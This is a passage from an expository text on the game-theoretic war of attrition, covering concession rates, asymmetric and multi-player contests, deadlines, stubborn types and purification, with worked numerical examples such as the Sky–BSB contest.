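The stopping rate rises without limit as t approaches 1, and G(t) reaches 1, so both players are certain to plan a stopping date before the end.

For example, suppose two firms are competing under a licence that lasts 100 weeks. Each loses £2 million a week while both are in the market, and a firm on its own would earn £4 million a week for the rest of the licence. The prize for outlasting the rival is therefore £400 million at the start but only £40 million in week 90. Each firm's concession rate is 0.5 per cent a week at first, 1 per cent by week 50 and 5 per cent by week 90. In the last weeks, the remaining profit is so small that a firm will wait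 only if its rival is very likely to leave soon.

With these numbers, the probability that both firms are still in the contest after t weeks is 1 − t/100, so the contest is equally likely to end in any week of the licence. On average, it lasts 50 weeks and the firms spend £200 million between them. This equals the average value of the prize when a firm wins it, which is half its initial value. The other half is lost because neither firm has the market to itself during the contest.

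If the prize instead stays fixed at £100 million and waiting costs £2 million a week, the stopping rate is 2 per cent a week throughout, and each firm has a 45 per cent chance of lasting 40 weeks. If there is a deadline at 40 weeks, the firms' payoffs at that date affect whether they randomise at all. Hendricks and his co-authors show that, if the prize does not shrink to nothing, players randomise only if both their leader payoffs fall to the level of their deadline payoffs on exactly the same date. They expect this condition to hold mainly in symmetric games and find that it fails in published models of patent races and of exit from declining industries.

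The formula can also fail at the start of the game. In the technology-adoption model that Hendricks and his co-authors discuss, the prize is zero when the race turns into a war of attrition. If the prize then grows in proportion to time, as kt, the stopping rate is c/(kt), and its integral over any initial interval is infinite. A player following the formula would stop immediately with probability one, so there is no equilibrium in which both players randomise.

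### Deciding once a week, a day or an hour

The continuous-time rate is also what remains of a game played in rounds when the rounds become very short. The Incidental Economist's *Analysis of the “War of Attrition” Game* solves a game in rounds by the same principle, with each player fighting just often enough to make the other indifferent. Suppose that two players decide once in every period of length Δ, that each pays cΔ if both stay, and that neither gets anything if both concede together. Conceding is worth zero. If the opponent concedes with probability p, staying gains v with probability p and costs cΔ otherwise. In a mixed equilibrium that is the same in every period, the future after both stay is also worth zero, so

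pv − (1 − p)cΔ = 0

p = cΔ/(v + cΔ)

Dividing p by the period length Δ gives c/(v + cΔ), which approaches c/v as Δ shrinks to zero. The probability of lasting until t is (1 + cΔ/v)^(−t/Δ), which approaches e^(−ct/v). The table shows the convergence for v = 10 and c = 1 per week.

| Length of period | Chance of conceding per period | Chance per period ÷ length in weeks | Chance of lasting ten weeks |
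|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 9.1% | 9.1% | 38.6% |
| Day | 1.41% | 9.9% | 37.0% |
| Hour | 0.06% | 10.0% | 36.8% |
| Continuous time | – | 10% | 36.8% |

The treatment of ties changes the discrete-time results but not the continuous-time limit. If two players who concede together split the prize, then with weekly decisions each player has a 9.5 per cent chance of conceding each week. Each expects a payoff of about 0.48, which is above zero because the opponent may concede in the same week. With daily decisions, the expected payoff falls to 0.07. Under this rule, the players' total expected costs equal the value of the prize only in the limit.

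Abreu and Gul derive their concession game from bargaining in rounds, in which the players make offers and are free to compromise. They show that when offers become very frequent, a player who drops a tough demand concedes to the other side almost at once. The order of offers does not affect this limit. The result depends on each player having a small chance of being stubborn, because a player known to be flexible cannot hold out against one who may be stubborn.

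### Where discrete and continuous time differ

In *Continuous-time Games of Timing*, Laraki, Solan and Vieille (2003) work with approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy. They note that such an equilibrium remains an approximate one, with a slightly larger ε, when continuous time is replaced with short enough periods. This holds even if the players do not know the lengths of the periods in advance.

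In the other direction, an equilibrium in rounds may have no continuous-time limit. Laraki and colleagues give the example of "grab the dollar", from Fudenberg and Tirole. Two players can each grab a dollar. A player who grabs alone gets 1, but if both grab in the same round, each loses 1. In the symmetric equilibrium, each grabs with probability one half in every round. Shortening the rounds does not change this probability, so the probability of grabbing per unit of time grows without limit. A player weighs the chance of winning against the risk of a collision, and the loss from a collision is the same however short the round is. In the war of attrition, a player instead weighs the chance of winning against the cost of one more round, which shrinks with the length of the round.

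In discrete time, a war of attrition with a final date generally has a single mixed equilibrium. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson find that it corresponds to the continuous-time equilibrium with no probability mass at time zero. The continuous-time equilibria with mass at zero correspond only to approximate equilibria in discrete time.

In continuous time, a heavy loss at the deadline eliminates the mixed equilibria. Hendricks and his co-authors cite a model of oil exploration in which a firm loses its lease if it has not drilled by a certain date. For example, suppose that two firms compete for a prize of £100 million, and that each loses £50 million if both are still there at the deadline. If neither gets anything from a tie, both can concede with a probability of one third in the last round, because staying is then worth 100/3 − (2/3)50 = 0. In continuous time, there is no last moment before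 the deadline when the firms could concede with this probability, and in equilibrium they cannot do so at any single date between the start and the deadline. This leaves only equilibria in which one firm concedes at the start.

Kreps and Wilson warn about a continuous-time equilibrium that seems credible but is not a limit of equilibria in the game played in rounds. Suppose everyone knows that the monopolist would rather tolerate an entrant than fight in any single round. In the last round, it has no future profits to protect, so it gives in. The entrant anticipates this and enters in the last round whatever happened before, so fighting in the second-last round protects nothing either. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round. In continuous time, however, some time always remains before the final date, and protecting the profits from that time is worth more than the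 cost of fighting for an instant. The monopolist can therefore credibly threaten to fight at every moment, and the entrant stays out.

Kreps and Wilson accept the deterrence equilibrium in continuous time only when the monopolist may be a type that prefers to fight, because it is then the limit of equilibria of the game played in rounds. For their game in which both sides may be stubborn, they let the two sides give in at alternating dates, half a round apart, and shorten the rounds. They are "quite sure" that the equilibria converge to the continuous-time one, although they have not checked every detail.

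## What happens when the players' payoffs differ?

The formula for a player's stopping rate contains only the other player's payoffs. Between identical players this makes no difference, but between unequal players the rates cross over. In the linear game, player 1 concedes at the rate that keeps player 2 indifferent, and player 2 at the rate that keeps player 1 indifferent:

λ_1 = c_2/v_2

λ_2 = c_1/v_1

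The player with the larger prize or lower costs needs a smaller chance of winning each week to make waiting worthwhile than its opponent does. Its opponent therefore concedes more slowly, so the player with more to gain is more likely to give up first.

Levin gives an example in which the players value the prize at 10 and 5. Suppose player 1 values it at 10 and each player pays 1 per week.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 |
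|---|---|---|
| Value of the prize | 10 | 5 |
| Stopping rate per week | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Average planned date | Week 5 | Week 10 |
| Chance of winning | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Expected winnings | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Expected cost | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Expected payoff | 0 | 0 |

The contest ends at a combined rate of 0.3 per week, so it lasts 3.33 weeks on average. Player 1's concession rate is 0.2 per week, so player 1 concedes first with probability 2/3. Player 1 therefore wins 10 with probability 1/3, and player 2 wins 5 with probability 2/3, so each has expected winnings of 3.33. Both pay 1 per week for an average of 3.33 weeks, so each has an expected net payoff of zero.

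In equilibrium, every date a player might choose must also give that player the same expected payoff. Player 1 has a prize of 10 and an opponent who concedes at rate 0.1, as in the earlier example with identical players, so every date gives it an expected payoff of zero and conceding more slowly would not help. If player 2 plans to concede at t, its expected winnings and its expected cost are both 5(1 − e^(−0.2t)), so its expected payoff is also zero whatever t is. *N-Player War of Attrition with Complete Information* (Wang, 2022) does the same calculation for any values and costs and always gets zero.

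The same calculation gives BSB a better chance of winning than Sky. Suppose again that each valued the market at £400 million, with Sky losing £2 million a week and BSB £8 million. Sky then concedes at a rate of 2 per cent a week and BSB at 0.5 per cent. The contest lasts 40 weeks on average, and BSB wins four times in five despite losing money four times as fast. Sky expects to spend £80 million for a one-in-five chance of £400 million, while BSB expects to spend £320 million for a four-in-five chance. Without disputing the arithmetic, Levin finds this kind of result odd, Myatt calls it "quirky", and Gieczewski (2023), in *Evolving Wars of Attrition*, calls it implausible.

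### Other differences between players

When the players differ in patience, each player's rate of concession likewise depends on the other's discount rate. Suppose that in the earlier game, with a large award of £60 million and a small one of £40 million, player 1 discounts the future at 10 per cent a year and player 2 at 5 per cent. Player 2 must still concede at 20 per cent a year to keep player 1 indifferent, but player 1 concedes at only 10 per cent. The patient player therefore settles for the small award two times in three. Each player still expects £40 million, the value of the small award.

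Each player's concession rate depends on its rival's payoffs. When costs change over time, this dependence affects the timing of concessions as well as the odds. Suppose two firms each value the prize at £100 million. Firm 1 loses £4 million a week in winter and £2 million in summer, while firm 2 loses £2 million in winter and £4 million in summer. Firm 1 concedes at 2 per cent a week in winter and 4 per cent in summer. Each firm is more likely to quit in the season when it loses less, because its rival loses more then.

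A growing prize can give one player a chance of never conceding. If both prizes grow by 2 per cent a week, as in the earlier example, there is no equilibrium of this kind. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* allows for equilibria in which only one player is certain to concede eventually. Suppose that firm 1's prize grows from £100 million at 2 per cent a week, while firm 2's stays at £100 million and both pay £2 million a week. Firm 2's stopping rate starts at 2 per cent and shrinks as firm 1's prize grows, so firm 2 has a 37 per cent chance of never conceding. Firm 2 is willing to hold out because firm 1, which still concedes at 2 per cent a week, is certain to leave eventually. The growth in firm 1's prize cuts its chance of winning from a half to 37 per cent.

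Asako (2015), in *One-Sided Games in a War of Attrition*, studies contests in which one side faces a constant risk of being forced out and the other faces none, such as a price war between a small store and a large firm. In the 10-against-5 example, suppose that player 2 goes bankrupt at a rate of 0.04 per week, which leaves it with nothing, just as conceding would. Player 1 is indifferent when player 2 leaves at a rate of 0.1, whatever the reason, so player 2 concedes voluntarily at a rate of only 0.06. The risk of bankruptcy then changes neither the odds nor the average length of the contest. If player 2 went bankrupt at a rate above 0.1, player 1 would never concede, and player 2 would leave at the start.

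Asako's formula also adds the rate of defeat to player 1's stopping rate, but this does not follow from the payoffs in his model. Player 2's expected gain from fighting on is zero, so it loses nothing through bankruptcy, and player 1 does not need to concede faster to keep player 2 in the contest. Wang extends the game so that every player can be defeated, and finds that a player's risk of defeat lowers only that player's own stopping rate, as long as defeat is no worse than conceding.

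### What a larger prize changes

Raising player 1's value lowers player 2's stopping rate but does not affect player 1's own rate, which depends on c_2 and v_2. The table keeps v_2 at 5 and both costs at 1.

| Player 1's value | Player 1's rate | Player 2's rate | Player 1 wins | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% | 2.5 weeks |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 33% | 3.3 weeks |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 20% | 4 weeks |
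| 100 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 5% | 4.8 weeks |

Both players have an expected payoff of zero in every row. As v_1 grows, player 1 wins a bigger prize but wins less often and pays for longer. Player 2 wins more often, but the added cost of the longer contest cancels the gain. The average length approaches five weeks because player 1 always leaves at a rate of 0.2 per week, while player 2's rate of leaving falls toward zero.

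In general, player 1 wins with probability

(c_1/v_1) / (c_1/v_1 + c_2/v_2)

Player 1's chance of winning rises with its own cost. If c_1 goes from 1 to 2 in the 10-against-5 example, player 2 must concede at a rate of 0.2 instead of 0.1 to keep player 1 indifferent, and player 1's chance of winning rises from a third to a half. A subsidy that cut c_1 from 1 to 0.5 would lower that chance to a fifth and leave player 1's expected payoff at zero.

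These comparisons are between two equilibria and do not describe how players would get from one to the other. Suppose that v_1 doubles from 10 to 20 and player 2 keeps conceding at a rate of 0.1 a week. Waiting is now worth 2 a week to player 1 and costs 1, so player 1 would stop conceding. Player 2 would then want to leave at once. The players reach the new mixed equilibrium only if player 2 lowers its rate to exactly 0.05, although player 2's own payoffs have not changed.

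The result also depends on the opponent knowing that the prize has grown. In models where each player knows only its own valuation, a player with a higher valuation typically holds out for longer. Wang points out that the two results do not conflict. The private-valuation result compares a player with a high valuation to the same player with a low one, while the opponent behaves the same way in both cases. The public-valuation result compares two players who know each other's valuations and adjust to them.

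The crossing also makes the contest wasteful. In the 10-against-5 example, the players spend 6.67 between them on average, and the player who values the prize less wins it two-thirds of the time. Giving player 1 the prize at the start would leave the players better off by 10 in total.

### When one player may leave at the start

Mass at time zero gives this game a whole family of equilibria, as it does between identical players. Suppose that player 2 concedes at the very start with probability q and otherwise concedes at its usual rate of 0.1, while player 1 concedes at 0.2 as before. Player 1 now expects

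q v_1 = 10q

and player 2 still expects zero.

Player 1 wins either at once, with probability q, or in a third of the contests that continue. Its overall chance of winning is therefore q + (1 − q)/3, which equals one half when

q = 1/4

So if player 2 leaves at once with probability q = 1/4, the two players are equally likely to win. Player 1's chance of winning rises to 2/3, reversing the original odds, when q = 1/2, and to 0.9 when q = 0.85.

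Player 1 could instead be the one who leaves at time zero with positive probability. If that probability is p, player 2's expected payoff is 5p and player 1's is zero. The table shows both cases.

| Who may leave at once | Player 1 wins | Player 1 expects | Player 2 expects | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, probability 50% | 17% | 0 | 2.5 | 1.7 weeks |
| Player 1, probability 25% | 25% | 0 | 1.25 | 2.5 weeks |
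| Neither | 33% | 0 | 0 | 3.3 weeks |
| Player 2, probability 25% | 50% | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 weeks |
| Player 2, probability 50% | 67% | 5 | 0 | 1.7 weeks |
| Player 2, probability 85% | 90% | 8.5 | 0 | 0.5 weeks |

At most one player can leave at time zero with positive probability, so the mixed equilibria form a one-parameter family. At one end of the family player 1 almost certainly leaves immediately, and at the other end player 2 does. The pure-strategy outcomes are the limits at the two ends, but are not part of the family. The players' payoffs don't determine which equilibrium is played, so with v_1 = 10 and v_2 = 5, player 1's chance of winning can be anything between zero and one.

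How large q must be to even the odds depends on how unequal the players are. In general, for a stronger player 1 to win half the time,

q = ½ (1 − (v_2/c_2)/(v_1/c_1))

To do as well as its opponent, a much stronger player needs a higher probability that the opponent concedes at the start. With v_1 = 20 this probability is 0.375, and it never exceeds one half, however large v_1 becomes.

The mass at time zero changes only what happens at the first instant. Even in the equilibrium where player 1 wins nine times in ten, it wins only a third of the contests that continue past time zero. Anyone who studied only price wars that had lasted a month would see the high-value firm lose two out of three, whatever q was, and could not estimate q from them.

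Private information can produce the same pattern. In an example of Wang's, one player's cost is either low or high, and only that player knows which. If the cost is high, the player leaves at once, because the others concede too slowly to make waiting worthwhile. If it is low, the player randomises. The others therefore face a mass at time zero equal to the probability of a high cost, and each has an expected payoff of that probability times its own prize. The informed player's expected payoff is zero, so only the other players benefit from the private information.

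In Nalebuff and Riley's game, where all valuations are private, the equilibria again form a family with one parameter, but they need not differ at time zero. Suppose that there are two groups of animals, and that valuations in each are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let y_1 and y_2 be the valuations of the animals from groups 1 and 2 that concede at a given moment. Nalebuff and Riley's solution can be written as

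y_2/(1 − y_2) = K y_1/(1 − y_1)

where any positive K gives an equilibrium. When K is 1, the two groups behave identically. When K is 1/3, an animal with a valuation of 0.5 in group 1 gives up at the same moment as one with a valuation of 0.25 in group 2, so it loses to every group 2 animal that values the prize at more than 0.25. Group 2 fights harder throughout the contest, although the two groups have the same valuations and neither has a positive probability of conceding at the start.

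### Three or more players

Some contests end as soon as one of several players gives in, and all the others win. Kambe (2019), in *An N-person war of attrition with the possibility of a noncompromising type*, gives the example of former classmates who need someone to organise a reunion. Each would rather somebody else did it, and each loses by waiting.

It makes no difference to player i which of the others concedes, as long as one of them does. With N players, the indifference condition therefore applies to the sum of the others' rates:

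sum of λ_n over all n other than i = c_i/v_i

Kambe calls the rate on the right-hand side player i's threshold rate. In his model, waiting hurts a player only by delaying the payoff, so the threshold is the discount rate times a volunteer's payoff, divided by the cost of volunteering.

There are N such equations. Adding them up counts each player's rate N − 1 times, so the combined rate of all the players is

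Λ = (c_1/v_1 + ... + c_N/v_N) / (N − 1)

and each player's own rate is what remains after subtracting its threshold:

λ_i = Λ − c_i/v_i

With two players, this gives the crossed rates again, and a player's own threshold has no effect on their stopping rate. With more players, a player's own threshold also appears in Λ, but its overall effect on their stopping rate is still negative. The player with the lowest threshold, who is the strongest, has the highest stopping rate.

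Wang applies this to three firms in a market that has shrunk and now has room for only two. Their fixed costs are 39, 40 and 41 per period. While all three stay, they lose 3, 4 and 5 per period. After one leaves, the two that remain earn profits of 25, 24 or 23 per period, in the same order. If the value of winning is proportional to those profits, the most efficient firm leaves 52 per cent of the time, the middle one 34 per cent and the least efficient 14 per cent. Consumers gain 162 per period from low prices during the price war and 128 afterwards. Total welfare is still lower during the war, at 150 per period against 175 to 177 afterwards, because the firms lose money. The best outcome would be for the least efficient firm to leave immediately.

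Adding players makes the wait longer. If every player values the prize at 10 and pays 1 per week, the contest lasts five weeks on average with two players, 6.7 weeks with three and nine weeks with ten. A larger group has more people who could concede, but each concedes so much more slowly, because more others might concede first, that the combined rate falls.

### When not everyone can randomise

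With two players, both rates are always positive. With three or more, the solution can fail. Take three players with thresholds of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The combined rate is

Λ = (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3

and the individual rates are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.1. A player cannot concede at a negative rate, so there is no equilibrium in which all three randomise over the same dates. Player 3 will wait only if the other two concede at a combined rate of 0.4. But player 1 stays indifferent only if player 2 concedes at 0.1 or less, and player 2 only if player 1 does the same. Together they can offer player 3 at most 0.2.

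For three players, all the rates are positive only if the largest threshold is smaller than the sum of the other two. In *Memoryless-Strategy Equilibria of a N-Player War of Attrition Game with Complete Information*, Wang (2025) states the general condition in terms of v_i/c_i, the number of weeks of waiting that the prize is worth. The weakest player's ratio must be at least (N − 1)/N times the harmonic mean of all the players' ratios. In the example, the ratios are 10, 10 and 2.5 weeks, with a harmonic mean of 5, so the weakest player's 2.5 is below the required minimum of about 3.3.

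Small differences in costs can break the condition. When Wang raises the three firms' fixed costs to 61, 62 and 63, they lose 25, 26 and 27 per period during the war and would earn only 3, 2 and 1 after winning it. Winning is then worth three times as much to the most efficient firm as to the least efficient, even though their costs are almost equal, and the least efficient firm's stopping rate is negative.

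A mixed equilibrium can still exist if some players do not randomise. Kambe shows that at least two players must be randomising at any moment of the contest, while others may wait. A player is willing to wait if the combined rate of those who randomise is at least its threshold. With thresholds of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, there is no equilibrium in which players 1 and 2 randomise and player 3 waits. Players 1 and 2 would have a combined rate of 0.2, which is below player 3's threshold, so player 3 would rather leave.

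Players 1 and 3 can randomise while player 2 waits. Player 1 then concedes at a rate of 0.4 per week and player 3 at 0.1, as they would without player 2, and their combined rate of 0.5 is more than enough to keep player 2 in. If players 1 and 2 each value the prize at 10 and pay 1 per week, the contest lasts two weeks on average. Player 1 is the one who concedes in four contests out of five, and expects zero. Player 2 always wins and expects 10 − 2 = 8. Players 1 and 2 have identical payoffs and could swap roles, so the players' payoffs do not determine which of the two gets the 8.

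The set of players who randomise can also change during the contest. This happens in Kambe's game when each player may be unable to volunteer. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Multiplayer War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Information*, find a similar pattern when valuations are private. In their model, one player may give in at the start, and some of the others wait before they begin to concede.

The calculation changes again if the winners care who leaves. Suppose three firms each pay 1 per week, and the two that remain gain 20 each if the large firm leaves but 10 each if a small firm does. The large firm is indifferent between staying and leaving if the two small ones concede at a combined rate of 0.1 per week, so each concedes at 0.05. Each small firm gains 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 per week from the chance that the other small firm leaves. To cover its weekly cost, it needs another 0.5 from the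 chance that the large firm leaves, so the large firm must concede at 0.025. The large firm concedes at half the rate of each small one because its departure is worth twice as much to the firms that stay.

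## Is it believable that the stronger player gives up sooner?

When player 1 values the prize at 10, player 2 values it at 5, and each pays 1 per week, player 1 is the stronger player but concedes first in two out of three contests where neither leaves at the start. Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson (1986), in *Reputation and Patience in the “War of Attrition”*, suggest that the weaker player should concede immediately instead. They do not dispute that each player's concession rate in the mixed equilibrium depends on the other's prize, but the same payoffs also allow equilibria in which player 2 usually leaves at once.

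To choose between the equilibria, Kornhauser and colleagues add a chance that each player follows a fixed "irrational" strategy. With some such strategies, only one equilibrium remains, and in it the weaker player (the more impatient one, for example) concedes at the start. Later authors changed the game in other ways and got similar results. Myatt explains that a player in the classic game loses nothing by threatening to stay for ever. With each of these changes, making the threat carries a loss, so only a player with enough to gain will make it.

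### A deadline

Suppose the contest must end by week 20, and the players split the prize if both are still there. Half the prize is worth 5 to player 1, who would therefore rather wait for the deadline than concede once five weeks or fewer remain. Half is worth only 2.5 to player 2. If the deadline is T, player i prefers waiting to the end from the date

t_i = T − v_i/(2c_i)

which is week 15 for player 1 and week 17.5 for player 2. As *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* proves, players with a constant prize and a deadline can both randomise only if these dates coincide. Here they are two and a half weeks apart, so there is no mixed equilibrium.

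As in the earlier example of a regulator who divides the market, the first player to become willing to wait wins. Player 1 will not concede after week 15, so player 2 leaves by then. Since player 1 would wait up to ten weeks for a certain win, each further step of the reasoning moves player 2's exit ten weeks earlier, until player 2 concedes at the start.

A deadline of 1,000 weeks gives the same outcome, although the players then have to reason backwards through about a hundred ten-week steps. A tiny difference between the players is also enough. With values of 10 and 9.99 and a deadline of 20 weeks, the two dates are 50 minutes apart, and the player with 9.99 still concedes at the start. Few managers would give up a market because of a 50-minute difference between two dates fifteen weeks away.

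The outcome also depends on what the players get at the deadline. In the table, the values stay at 10 and 5, and only that payment changes.

| Payment to players 1 and 2 at week 20 | Player 1 prefers to wait from | Player 2 prefers to wait from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the prize (5 and 2.5) | Week 15 | Week 17.5 | Player 2 leaves at once |
| 2.5 each | Week 17.5 | Week 17.5 | Mixed equilibria survive |
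| Nothing | Week 20 | Week 20 | Mixed equilibria survive |
| 2 and 3 | Week 18 | Week 17 | Player 1 leaves at once |

A deadline therefore favours the player who gains more from reaching it, relative to the cost of waiting. If the players split the prize equally at the deadline, this is the player who values the prize more, but under another rule it may be the other player.

### Players who never quit

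Another change is to give each player a small probability z_i of being stubborn. A stubborn player can be rational. Levin describes one whose costs of continuing are negative, and Myatt mentions a firm that would stay profitable even if its rival never left.

A flexible player, meaning one who is not stubborn, still has to be indifferent between dates, so the rates at which the players concede, allowing for possible stubbornness, stay at λ_1 = 0.2 and λ_2 = 0.1. But they cannot concede at these rates for ever. If player 1 has no mass at time zero, the probability that player 1 is still there at t is e^(−λ_1 t). Once this has fallen to z_1, every flexible player 1 has left. With z_1 = 1 per cent, that happens at

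ln(100)/0.2 = 23 weeks

For player 2 the same calculation gives 46 weeks. In equilibrium, the two dates must be the same. A flexible player 2 who was still there after week 23 would know that player 1 was stubborn, and would leave immediately. Player 1 would then wait for that date instead of conceding shortly before it. The only way to bring player 2's date forward is for player 2 to concede at time zero with some probability q. Levin's condition for the dates to coincide is

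q = 1 − z_2 z_1^(−λ_2/λ_1)

which gives q = 0.9 when both players are stubborn with probability 1 per cent. Unlike the original game, this one has a single equilibrium.

The crossed rates now help the stronger player. A flexible player 1 would concede quickly, so staying is good evidence that player 1 is stubborn. After 20 weeks, the probability that player 1 is stubborn has risen from 1 per cent to 55 per cent. If player 2 never conceded at the start, the probability that player 2 is stubborn would have reached only 7 per cent. Because player 2 would build a reputation for stubbornness more slowly than player 1, it usually gives up at the start.

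The table shows the probability that the weaker player leaves at once when both players are equally likely to be stubborn.

| Chance that each player is stubborn | Values 10 and 5 | Values 10 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 21% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 60% |
| 0.0001% | 99.9% | 75% |

The weaker player leaves at once more often as stubbornness becomes less likely. But when the players are nearly equal, immediate exit is almost certain only if the chance of stubbornness is extremely small. With values of 10 and 9, that chance must fall to one in ten billion before the weaker player leaves at once 90% of the time.

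If Sky and BSB each valued the market at £400 million and each had a 1 per cent chance of being stubborn, BSB would leave at once with probability 97 per cent. BSB would still win four in five of the contests that got past the start, because the stopping rates have not changed. The possibility of stubborn players makes the stronger player the likely winner overall, but the stronger player still concedes sooner in contests that get past the start.

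### Whose stubbornness?

These figures are for players who are equally likely to be stubborn. If player 1 has a 1 per cent chance of being stubborn and player 2 has a 10 per cent chance, player 1's larger prize offsets player 2's greater chance of being stubborn, and neither player leaves at the start. If the chances are one in a million for player 1 and 1 per cent for player 2, player 1 leaves at once with probability 99 per cent, despite valuing the prize twice as much. An outsider could hardly measure chances this small.

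When two players have equal payoffs, the probability that one gives up immediately depends only on the ratio of their chances of being stubborn. In the two-player game that *Reputational Spillovers* uses as its benchmark, the player less likely to be stubborn leaves at once with probability 1 − z_j/z_i, where z_j is that player's chance of being stubborn and z_i is the opponent's. Chances of 1 and 2 per cent therefore lead to immediate exit half the time, as do chances of one and two in a million.

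A tough reputation can also be a disadvantage. In the main model of *Reputational Spillovers*, a central player bargains with two opponents at once and is either stubborn in both disputes or flexible in both. Conceding to one opponent reveals that the central player is flexible, which ends the other dispute too. The central player never does better than it would in two separate disputes, and does worse if its initial reputation lies between those of its opponents. The opponent with the weakest reputation may gain. A debtor government negotiating with several groups of creditors is in this position if all of them can see each concession.

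### Paying for one's own plan

The third change makes a player pay for some of the time it planned to stay, even if the opponent leaves early. Suppose the winner pays the cost of staying until the loser's date, as before, plus a fraction β of the cost of the remaining time up to its own planned date. Myatt notes that this is the same as the winner having a probability β of failing to notice that the opponent has left. The game is then a mixture of the first-price and second-price all-pay auctions.

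With a weekly cost of 1, player i is indifferent between dates if

v_i g_j(t) = 1 − (1 − β) G_j(t)

The left-hand side is the expected gain per unit of time from planning to stay a little longer. The right-hand side is the expected cost, which is 1 if the opponent is still there and β if the opponent has left. Nobody plans to stay beyond the opponent's latest possible date, because doing so would cost more without improving the chance of winning. The latest dates must therefore be equal. With values of 10 and 5, this requires player 2 to concede at time zero with probability

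1/(1 + √β)

When β is 1, each player pays for its whole plan, and player 2 leaves immediately with a probability of 50 per cent. That probability rises to 76 per cent when β is 0.1 and to 91 per cent when β is 0.01. A small preparation cost of the kind described earlier has the same effect on players with values of 10 and 5.

A flexible player 2 also has a figure of 91 per cent when each side is stubborn with probability 1 per cent (0.90/0.99). The match is no coincidence, because Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026) prove in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* that, when valuations are private, the two changes lead to the same differential equation, with β equal to the probability of stubbornness. The two methods are therefore not independent evidence for immediate exit. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero also object to stubborn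 players on principle, because game theory is supposed to study rational ones, but paying for part of one's own plan gives the same answer without irrational players.

### Definite dates instead of coin tosses

Another reason to doubt the mixed equilibrium is that managers do not choose closing dates at random. The standard reply is that private valuations can produce the same pattern of dates, and the indifference condition shows how.

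Suppose that waiting costs 1 per week and a player values the prize at y. Waiting a moment longer is worthwhile if y times the opponent's stopping rate is more than 1. At any date, players with high valuations therefore want to continue, and the player about to quit is the one for whom the two sides are equal. If y_i(t) is the valuation at which player i quits at t, player j's stopping rate must be

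λ_j(t) = 1/y_i(t)

This is the formula from the game with known values, with the quitting player's valuation in place of v_i. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero show that each valuation has a single best date to quit, so nobody randomises.

The table compares two cases. In the first, each firm's valuation is private and drawn from the same uniform distribution. In the second, both firms are known to value the prize at exactly 10. The private-value columns come from the symmetric equilibrium.

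| | Valuations from 9 to 11 | Valuations from 9.9 to 10.1 | Both exactly 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of firms would quit by | Week 2.7 | Week 2.9 | Week 2.9 |
| Half would quit by | Week 6.6 | Week 6.9 | Week 6.9 |
| Three quarters would quit by | Week 13.7 | Week 13.9 | Week 13.9 |

In the first column, a firm with a valuation of 9.5 quits in week 2.7, one with 10 in week 6.6 and one with 10.5 in week 13.7. The stopping rate falls slowly from 1/9 to 1/11 as the firms with lower valuations drop out. With a narrower range of valuations, the distribution of quitting dates gets closer to the exponential one from the mixed equilibrium. Game theorists call this argument purification, which goes back to John Harsanyi.

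Purification gives each firm only a weak reason to choose its own date. A firm that values the prize at 10 and quits in week 2.7 instead of week 6.6 loses about 0.06 on average, or 0.6 per cent of the prize. With the narrower range, it loses a tenth as much from the equivalent mistake. If a manager has misjudged the rival slightly, quite a different date could be better.

The argument also works for unequal players, and it reproduces the result that Kornhauser and colleagues object to. Suppose player 1's valuation lies between 9.9 and 10.1 and player 2's between 4.95 and 5.05. Player 1's stopping rate must then stay close to 0.2 and player 2's close to 0.1. Within each player's range, a higher valuation means a later stopping date. But if neither player leaves at the start, player 1 wins only about a third of the contests, even though player 1's lowest possible valuation is almost double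 player 2's highest. Purification shows that the dates can look random without anyone randomising, but it does not explain why the players would be in this equilibrium rather than one in which player 2 leaves at once.

### Private values do not settle the choice

The equilibria in Nalebuff and Riley's continuum can be very different. Suppose both players' valuations are exponentially distributed with a mean of 10. In the symmetric equilibrium, a player with a valuation of 10 stays for five weeks. In another equilibrium, player 1 stays for 1.7 weeks at that valuation and player 2 stays for 15 weeks. Player 1 then wins only one contest in four, although nothing that affects payoffs differs between the players.

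Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero classify the continuum using the function

Λ(θ) = ∫ f(x) / (x(1 − F(x))) dx

where F is the distribution of valuations, f is its density and the integral runs from some fixed valuation up to θ. If Λ falls without limit as θ approaches the lowest possible valuation, neither player concedes at time zero with positive probability, and the equilibria differ in how aggressive the two players are relative to each other. The exponential distribution is an example. If Λ approaches a finite limit, as it does whenever the lowest valuation is above zero, the equilibria differ in the probability that one player leaves at the start. Nalebuff and Riley had already drawn this distinction in 1985, without requiring the two distributions to be equal.

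Adding a small chance that a player is stubborn again leaves only one equilibrium. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* explains why. Without stubborn players, those with the highest valuations hold out without limit, so no condition links the end of one player's range of quitting dates to the end of the other's. With stubborn players, no flexible player stays past the date by which every flexible opponent would have quit. Both ranges must therefore end on the same date, and this condition singles out one equilibrium. If the two players have the same distribution of valuations, that equilibrium is the symmetric one.

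Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero claim in their abstract that this works only if valuations have an upper bound, and they advise modellers to choose bounded distributions. But in a note at the end of their proof, they conclude that the selected equilibrium is unique whether or not valuations are bounded, because a player who has to pay for its own plan will not plan to stay for ever. They add that the abstract and the main proposition need revising. The exponential distribution is therefore as usable as any other.

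### Strength as the opponent sees it

The symmetric equilibrium requires players who look alike to each other. *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition* (Myatt, 2025) studies players who look different, and Myatt's 2005 paper sets out the argument in detail. Each player knows its own valuation, but the two valuations come from different distributions, so a player can look weak to its opponent while valuing the prize more than its opponent does.

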